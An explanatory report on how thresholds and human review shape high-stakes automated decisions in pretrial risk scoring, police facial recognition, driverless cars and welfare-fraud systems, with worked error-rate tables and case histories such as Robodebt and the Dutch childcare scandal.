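# AI and human judgement in high-stakes public decisions: courts, facial recognition and self-driving cars

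## How does a machine's prediction become a decision?

Courts, police forces and car companies use software to make, or help make, decisions that can lead to someone's imprisonment or death. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Detectives use facial recognition software to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with millions of stored photographs and receive a ranked list of lookalikes. On public roads, some cars steer and brake while a human driver watches, and others carry passengers without a driver. In each case, a person or a machine acts on an uncertain estimate, and some of those actions will be mistakes. The technology differs greatly between these systems. A pretrial score can be a sum of points that a clerk could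 add up by hand, while a driverless car runs neural networks on a constant stream of sensor data.

People usually play some part in the decision. The judge still rules, an officer reviews the possible facial matches, and the driver is supposed to watch the road. Whether they correct the machine's mistakes or add their own depends a good deal on what the software shows them and on who has already decided what should follow from its output.

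### Prediction and decision

A prediction estimates how likely an event is, while a decision settles what to do about it. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a defendant, if released, will miss court or be arrested again. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the judge can't tell from it alone whether to release him. The usual link between prediction and decision is a threshold, the score above which a prediction triggers an action. The same defendant with the same prediction would stay in jail under a threshold of 25% but go home under one of 40%.

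*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) notes that even a system that acts on its predictions without human involvement uses a rule to turn them into decisions, such as a risk level below which defendants go free.

Some tools visibly separate the prediction from the decision. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) analyses, computes its scores from nine risk factors, including the current offence, pending charges and earlier convictions. For the risk of new criminal activity, a defendant can receive up to 13 points, which are then converted into six levels. Defendants with 9 points and 13 points are both placed at level six. A separate "Decision Making Framework" then combines the levels in a matrix to recommend either release on a signed promise to return or cash bail. A county could change which defendants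 are recommended for cash bail by changing the matrix, without changing any scores.

### A thousand defendants

The table below describes 1,000 invented defendants, so it can include what each of them would do after release. A real court sees outcomes only for the people it releases, a problem that researchers call selective labels. Of the 1,000 defendants, 200 would miss court or face a new arrest. This 20% share is the base rate, which is how common the predicted event is among the cases judged. A model has sorted the defendants into five groups, and its estimates are calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the group with a predicted risk of 40%, for example, 40% would miss court or face a new arrest.

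| Estimated risk | Defendants | Would miss court or face a new arrest | Would do neither | False positives if the court detains this group and every riskier one | False negatives under the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 130 | 80 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 290 | 40 |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 | 515 | 15 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 | 800 | 0 |
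| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | | |

"Positive" here means an alarm. A false positive is an alarm about a danger or a match that isn't there, which in this court means jailing someone who would have come back without trouble. A false negative is a danger or a match that the system or person misses, which here means releasing a defendant who then fails to appear or is arrested again.

If the court detains only the 60% group, it holds 40 people needlessly and misses 140. Lowering the threshold to 40% raises needless detentions to 130 and cuts misses to 80. At 20%, there are 290 needless detentions and 40 misses. Each step down adds more needless detentions per miss avoided than the last: 1.5 going from 60% to 40%, 4 at the next step, 9 at the one after that, and 19 when the court detains the last group. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so the court would need better predictions to do that.

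Adding up the errors does not help either. Detaining the top two groups produces 210 errors, while releasing everybody produces 200, so by that count a court with no forecasts does better. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives a more extreme example. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. A useful account has to give the error profile, meaning how many errors a decision process makes, of which kinds, how severe they are, and whom they affect.

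When two groups have different base rates, applying one threshold to a calibrated score generally produces unequal error rates. The philosopher Robert Long illustrates this in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) with a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride, and they exclude everyone above a single cut-off. Stride is a calibrated measure here because a given length indicates the same chance of being too tall in men and in women. Because men are taller on average, more of them exceed the cut-off and fewer are short enough to go. In Long's figures, the rule wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who are short enough and 40 of the 80 men, a false positive rate of 20% for women and 50% for men. Long concludes that such a gap is not in itself unfair, which many critics of court risk scores dispute.

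### Setting the threshold by cost

If both errors are unavoidable, the sensible threshold depends on how bad each one is. Let p be the probability of the event, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting is a mistake only if the event was not going to happen, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake only if the event does happen, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

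(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces this threshold to medical papers by Pauker and Kassirer, published from 1975 onward, about when to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it for machine learning. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, which the paper points out need not be money.

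Suppose a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, so the invented court should detain everyone from the 10% group upwards. That means detaining 700 people, 515 of them needlessly, and releasing 15 who are false negatives. If one needless detention counts as one unit of harm, the total is 515 + (10 × 15) = 665, compared with 690 if the court starts at the 20% group and 800 if it detains everyone. Now suppose a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative. The threshold becomes 2/3, which no group reaches, so the court should release all 1,000 people. If one false negative counts as one unit, releasing everyone does 200 units of harm, compared with 220 for detaining only the riskiest hundred. The same forecasts can therefore justify detaining 700 people or nobody, depending on how the court weighs the two errors.

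Both ratios come from real work in criminal justice. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department chose ten to one for forecasts of which people under its supervision would commit or attempt murder. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treated a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, a ratio it described as broadly matching the preferences of the people who would use the forecasts and be affected by them.

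The Philadelphia case also shows how easily the ten-to-one ratio can be misapplied. The forecasters had about ten false positives for every false negative and thought this meant they had respected the ratio. The statistician Paul Seed objected, because the ratio determines the cut-off for each individual and is not a target for the error counts (in the invented court, the correct threshold gives 515 false positives and 15 false negatives). In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, Seed (2009) recounted the results for a validation sample of 33,190 people, 348 of whom were future offenders of the relevant kind. The model missed 198 of them and wrongly flagged 2,193 other people. If each miss counts as ten false positives, these errors total 4,173 units, whereas flagging nobody would have totalled 3,480. The model did worse because only 150 of the 2,343 people it flagged,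 about 6%, were true positives, and a ten-to-one ratio requires at least 9%. Seed did not propose letting everyone go as public policy. He suspected that ten to one undervalued a murder, and calculated that the model would roughly break even at 15 to one.

Each cost in the short formula has to measure how much worse the error is than the right decision in the same case. This matters because detention is expensive and harmful even when the person detained would have committed a crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) takes a case in which preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone. Putting 1 for a false positive and 2 for a false negative into the formula gives a threshold of one third, which is wrong. Releasing the future offender saves the cost of detaining him, so the net loss from a false negative is 2 − 1 = 1, and the correct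 threshold is one half.

### Who chooses the ratio

Researchers can estimate how many defendants miss court and what jail does to their jobs, but the data can't determine the ratio, meaning how many needless detentions one prevented crime is worth. Needless detention also harms different people (the defendant, the family and the neighbourhood) from those a mistaken release can harm, who are possible victims and those who rely on the courts. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) describes the relative costs as a policy choice by stakeholders, which is then built into the algorithm. Long doubts that adding up costs is enough, since jailing someone needlessly arguably violates a right, and moral theories differ over whether rights can be included in such a sum.

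If nobody chooses how to weigh false positives against false negatives, standard software typically uses a 50% cutoff, which treats them as equally bad. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* warns that the people affected seldom see them that way. The weighting should also depend on the action that follows the prediction. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) observes that where the response is support, a false positive may do little more than waste resources. A 30% risk of missing court might therefore justify a text message reminder but not jail.

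Judges also weigh one kind of error against the other, though they rarely put a number on the ratio. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret part of the difference between strict and lenient judges as a preference for one error over the other. Two judges could therefore agree that a defendant's risk is 30% but disagree about bail without either being mistaken, which makes it harder to score judges against a machine.

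Dominitz and Manski show that analysts can supply probabilities and leave public officials to choose the threshold for acting on them, provided the prediction model is correct. If the model is wrong, a threshold that suits the true probabilities may not suit the estimated ones, and officials cannot safely choose one without knowing how the estimates are wrong. A single threshold may also fail because the consequences of an error differ between cases. In a medical example, *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) calculates when software should treat a heart recording as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed chance of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the threshold drops from 0.381 to 0.218.

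### Faces and obstacles

A face match depends on how similar two faces must be to count as a match. The software compares a probe (the photograph searched) with a gallery (the database it is searched against), gives each pair a similarity score, and returns a candidate list of the closest faces. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist in the same way. One common scale runs from zero (least similar) to one (most similar). Computer Weekly reported that a test for two British police forces found equitable results across gender and ethnicity when the threshold for a match was set at 0.6.

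The chance that two photographs show the same person depends on both their similarity score and the base rate, which is how many of the people scanned are on the list, so a similarity of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives official figures for three days at the port of Holyhead, where the threshold was 0.64. The camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 people and raised no alerts. There were therefore no false positives, but these figures cannot show whether the system missed anyone on the list.

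Police also weigh missed identifications against false alarms when they set a threshold, usually without a formula. Essex Police run a system at a threshold of 55, on a different scale. Their scientific adviser considered 51 and judged that 1.7% more identifications were "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in the proportion of false alarms, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The two percentages are not enough to decide the question, because far more people walk past a camera than are on the list. College of Policing guidance, quoted in Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, asks forces to keep false alerts "to an acceptable level", so someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

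In 2024 British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches in searches of the national database of custody photographs. A review had found that the search tool suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The higher threshold greatly reduced the disparity. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that it also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56% to 14%, and that the chiefs reversed the order the following month after forces complained of losing leads. Because a possible match can be wrong, the fall does not show how many real suspects the higher threshold would have missed.

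The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car. Its sensors might detect a low, pale object in the lane, which the software estimates has a 2% chance of being a child and a 98% chance of being a plastic bag. If hitting a child is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the threshold for braking is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even though the object is almost certainly a bag. Elkan illustrates the general point with a bank that rightly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. But needless braking can also hurt people. With a lorry close behind, a hard stop is more dangerous, so the threshold rises. A car also has more options than a court. It can slow gently for half a second while the sensors gather more data, and it decides again many times a second using a new estimate of the probability. Where a neural network turns camera images directly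 into steering and braking, engineers may never have written down a threshold, but the car still brakes at some probabilities and not at others.

### What the person does

"A human in the loop" can mean at least five different jobs.

- Making the decision with advice. A judge reads a risk score along with the rest of the file and then rules. A ruling that departs from the system's recommendation is an override.
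- Approving an output. A person confirms or rejects what the software proposes before anything follows from it. In searches of the British custody database, a trained operator compares the suggested faces by eye, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms and looks for other evidence, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025).
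- Supervising continuously. With driver assistance, or Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver must watch the road throughout and step in unprompted.
- Answering when the machine asks. A driverless car, or Level 4, needs no human supervision within set places and conditions, but it can call on remote assistance: information or advice from a person elsewhere, who does not drive the car. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, proposed something similar for courts, a "Handoff Tree" that attaches an error rate to every prediction and passes the case to the judge when the uncertainty is too high.
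- Reviewing afterwards. Essex Police say they will go on checking alerts and outcomes to see whether a threshold of 55 still treats groups alike. A review cannot undo a wrongful stop, though it can change the setting for the next deployment.

Systems differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A case goes no further until the judge rules or the operator confirms the match, but a car keeps driving when its supervising driver looks away. If the software refers only low-confidence cases to a person, that person never sees its high-confidence errors. Whoever sets the threshold for referral therefore also determines which errors a human can catch. A judge who adopts every recommendation without reading it is only approving the software's outputs, even if the law treats the judge as the decision-maker.

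Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without giving enough weight to other evidence. Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think complementarity is possible in court because a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that is not in the data, while the software applies the same weights to the last file of the day as to the first.

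## Where do automated systems decide or advise in public life?

Pretrial scoring began long before modern machine learning. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the form the state introduced in March 2011. It had twelve questions worth up to 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The judge saw only the category, so scores of 6 and 13 looked the same.

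The Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine risk factors, gives judges separate predictions of whether a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence, according to APPR's *How the PSA works*. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed it using about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. National figures on the use of such tools are old. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group, estimated in 2017 that 25% of Americans lived in a jurisdiction with a validated pretrial tool, up from 10% four years earlier.

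A judge usually rules on release within minutes, at a hearing where the defendant can speak or have a lawyer speak. The lawyer can point out a wrong entry in the criminal record or argue that the score leaves something out. Persuading a judge that the tool gives a factor too much weight is much harder. A later hearing can change the ruling, but by then the defendant has already spent time in jail. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges in August 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Someone can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

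### Faces

British police mostly use facial recognition to search stored photographs. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that they ran 3,360 searches of the national database in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and, after an upgrade to the search algorithm, 85,000 in 2022. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the 2024 total at 252,798. By December 2025 the rate had passed 25,000 a month, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, including many of people the police never charged.

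A stored-photo search gives detectives time to look for other evidence before they arrest anyone, but they don't always do so. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. The database still held a photograph of him from 2021, when someone attacked him on a night out and officers mistook him for a suspect. He spent ten hours in a cell. Wilding reports that Choudhury learned of the facial recognition match only a week later, after he filed a complaint. A suspect who doesn't know that software picked him out can't challenge the match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* quotes the deputy information commissioner's complaint that nobody had told even her office, the official watchdog, about the database tool's bias.

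When a live camera raises an alert, officers nearby have to decide whether to stop someone before that person walks away. British forces scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live cameras, and the Home Office has announced funding for 40 more camera vans, which Statewatch's *England* (2026) says will bring the total to 50. London's police also plan to put cameras on street fixtures such as lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. They first tried this in Croydon, where more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

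The number of arrests per face scanned varies widely between police forces. London's cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests, or at most about one for every 3,100 faces. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000. Different watchlists and locations could explain much of the gap, so the ratio is a poor measure of how well the software works.

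People have no practical way to contest a live facial recognition scan, though the system deletes the data of anyone who does not match. Someone the police stop can offer identification, but they have to do so on the street, when officers are already treating them as a possible suspect.

Some police officers now have facial recognition on their phones. Forces in South Wales and Gwent use an app that identifies a person from a photograph, and 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling the same approach in November 2026, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group that opposes it. The group says Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of uses in South Wales but only 7% of the population. This comparison is about whom officers choose to scan, so the same gap could appear even if the app never made a mistake.

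American figures are less complete because thousands of agencies buy their own software. Clearview AI, which sells searches of photographs collected from the web, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used it nearly a million times. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in the same year that federal law enforcement had run about 60,000 searches before requiring any training. Live scanning is rarer in the United States than in Britain. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been sending alerts to New Orleans police for about two years.

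American immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app almost instantly shows the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, though an advisory by the legal group Just Futures Law (2026) describes each search as covering hundreds of millions of records. Officials said officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech* (2026) on MEAWW, an entertainment and news site.

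People have no right to refuse a scan by ICE's facial recognition app, and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years even if they are citizens, according to an official document reported in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Someone the app misidentifies therefore has to persuade the officer on the spot or contest the result from detention. Illinois and Chicago have sued over the app.

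### Cars

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It had opened in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In November it was giving more than half a million rides a week. California alone accounted for 1,528,823 rides in September, according to regulators' data cited by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

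A self-driving car decides within fractions of a second when to brake and steer, and it can get advice from remote assistants. In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Half of them worked in the Philippines. None of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions would disclose how often their assistants step in.

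Other road users can't object to a driverless car's choice as it happens, but they can complain or sue afterwards, and regulators can restrict the whole fleet. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to stop freeway rides and recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. Nusca (2026) writes in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that the company restored the rides gradually from late July and has now paused them in every city it serves. Corrections and faults can both reach thousands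 of cars quickly, and in this case the first correction did not work.

Far more cars have driver assistance. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software that covered about 2.9 million vehicles. That figure includes cars whose owners seldom or never switch the system on, and it excludes other manufacturers' cars. A driver can override the software at any moment by braking or steering, but may have only a second or two to notice that it is about to make a mistake.

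### Three benefits systems

Welfare agencies rarely have to decide quickly. If an agency suspects that someone has claimed too much, it can spend weeks checking before it demands repayment. In Michigan and Australia, officials removed much of that checking. In the Netherlands, staff still reviewed files, but neither their reviews nor the courts protected families from ruinous demands.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter created some false discrepancies. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in seven weeks, loses the job and honestly claims benefits for the remaining six. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so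 the worker appears to have hidden income in each of those six weeks.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants who later sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* said the agency posted many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. People could appeal, but some first heard of the accusation after the deadline for appeals had passed.

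The state later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in 2018:

| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often, which suggests that staff caught many errors. But the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely. Even with human involvement, 44% of findings were wrong, which is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. The people involved did not investigate each claim from scratch, and a reviewer who sees only the software's version of someone's earnings has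 little chance of noticing that the weekly figures are made up.

Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by the time Charette wrote. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Australia made almost the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. Benefit payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The government divided that total by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had declared. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016. Under it, a student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned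 A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income.

Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for payroll records. The new scheme required recipients to prove the government wrong, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't respond, the government could base a debt on the averaged figure. The scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week, compared with about 20,000 reviews a year previously.

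The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. A better algorithm for spotting discrepancies would not have solved the problem, because the software did what officials had designed it to do.

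In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to help choose whom to investigate, and a harsh reading of the law made the consequences ruinous. Childcare benefit could cover most of a family's nursery fees. If parents had left out a signature or could not prove they had paid their own share of the fees, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. It also stopped payments to whole groups of families because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud.

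From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and a member of staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. Reviewers therefore did not know what to check. Since almost any file might contain a small mistake, finding one could seem to confirm the suspicion. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld demands that they repay the entire benefit, even for small mistakes.

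The wrongful accusations and demands ran from about 2005 to 2019, starting well before the model was introduced. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government offered each recognised parent at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts, but compensation took years to reach some families. By then, some parents had lost their homes, jobs or custody of their children.

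### Time and reversibility

A person needs time to correct a machine, but the benefits cases show that time alone is not enough. The table compares the settings by how much time the responsible person has and by what a later correction can restore. Child-welfare screening, in which a score helps hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, belongs with the slower decisions.

| Setting | Human role | Time before the decision takes effect | What a later correction can restore |
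|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk score | A judge decides with advice | Usually minutes at the hearing | Liberty, but not the days in jail or a lost job |
| Search of stored photographs | An operator and an investigator check possible matches | Usually hours or days | A dropped lead costs little; an arrest can't be undone |
| Live camera alert | An officer nearby decides whether to stop someone | Seconds to a few minutes | A mistaken stop can end quickly, but not without intrusion |
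| Handheld face identification | An officer acts on the identity shown | Seconds to minutes | The record, but not time in detention; a deportation is very hard to reverse |
| Child-welfare screening | Hotline staff decide with advice | Minutes to days | Staff can close a needless investigation; harm to a child they missed may be permanent |
| Driver assistance | A driver supervises continuously | Often a second or two | Nothing if a crash kills someone; damage to the car is repairable |
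| Driverless car | A remote assistant answers requests | Fractions of a second in an emergency; longer if the car can wait | As with driver assistance, though a software fix may prevent a repeat |
| Benefit-fraud detection | Staff approve findings, or nobody does | Days to weeks | Money, but often not a lost home, job or family life |

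## How accurate are the risk scores used in courts?

Much of the American debate about court risk scores concerns two tools: the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose formula is published, and COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), whose formula is secret. Both rank defendants by risk better than chance would, but they get many defendants wrong.

### Nine factors and a matrix

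The PSA counts different factors towards each of its three predictions. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) and are for an invented 21-year-old arrested for stealing a car. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years.

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
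|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not counted | 2 | not counted |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | Level 4 of 6 | Level 5 of 6 | No violence flag |

He gets no points for the remaining factors: a violent current charge, a felony or violent conviction, a past sentence of incarceration, or an older missed court date. Small differences can change his scores. At 23 he would lose the two points for age and drop to level 4 for risk of a new arrest. If the current charge were violent, he would have 4 points in the last column, enough for a violence flag.

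People at the same risk level can have different arrest rates in different counties. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts the chance of no new arrest before trial at 94% for level 1, 74% for level 5 and 70% for level 6, the highest level.

APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells the local officials who write the matrix of recommendations to leave detention out, because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it. Under such a matrix, a high score leads to monthly check-ins or closer monitoring. By contrast, under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), certain weapons charges produce the recommendation "No Release Recommended" before staff apply the scores to the matrix. Such rules exist partly because someone with a clean record and a first-degree violent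 charge scores very low on the PSA. A bad recommendation may therefore come from a local rule about charges and have little to do with the prediction.

### COMPAS and other formulas

According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, COMPAS bases its risk scores on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The company behind it, Northpointe (now Equivant), told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment but would not disclose the calculations. Defendants can therefore check the answers but not how much each one counts, which was one of the complaints in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case.

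Researchers who have tried to reconstruct COMPAS think it mostly adds up weighted factors, as the PSA does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most deployed tools use such old statistical methods. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating a probability from a weighted sum, and to have been rounded to whole numbers. The only working example of modern machine learning that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

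More complicated models might not make risk scores much more accurate. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes research in which simple models, some short enough to fit on a page, matched the accuracy of complex ones on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. This is probably because a court tool usually has only an age, a criminal record and a few other facts, which leaves little for a complex model to find. Machine learning does best with rich material such as images, audio or text. The same research found that models built in one jurisdiction often did poorly in another.

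### What an AUC of 0.7 means

Researchers usually report a tool's ranking accuracy as its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.7 means that the score puts seven in ten such pairs in the right order, which is different from classifying 70% of defendants correctly.

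*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The model that sorted the 1,000 invented defendants earlier has an AUC of about 0.78. At the same base rate, a court using any of these real tools would generally face a worse trade-off between needless detentions and missed offenders than the invented court did.

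Tools for sentencing do about as well. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies covering 597,665 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tool's developers, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Smaller studies and those with a developer among the authors tended to report better results. Fourteen of the 16 larger, independent studies still had a high risk of bias. Many relied on records from a single state, so they missed anyone who moved and reoffended elsewhere.

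The two reviews report fairly similar numbers but describe them in very different words. Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial tools' validity "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the evidence for sentencing tools "poor to moderate". There is no agreed scale for describing AUCs in words, so it's safer to rely on the numbers.

An AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. A tool could have an AUC of 1, ranking every reoffender above every non-reoffender, while assigning a 70% risk to people with a 30% chance of reoffending. Conversely, if 20% of defendants miss court or face a new arrest, a tool that gives everyone a risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A judge who applies a threshold needs a tool that is well calibrated and also separates higher-risk defendants from lower-risk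 ones.

Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration. Both tested Static-99, a tool for assessing people convicted of sexual offences. In one study it predicted 90% more reoffenders than there were, and in the other 30% more.

### When violence is rare

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, report that usually 3% or fewer of defendants are arrested for violence while awaiting trial. Because these arrests are so rare, even a fairly informative risk score will be wrong about most of the defendants it flags as likely to be arrested for violence.

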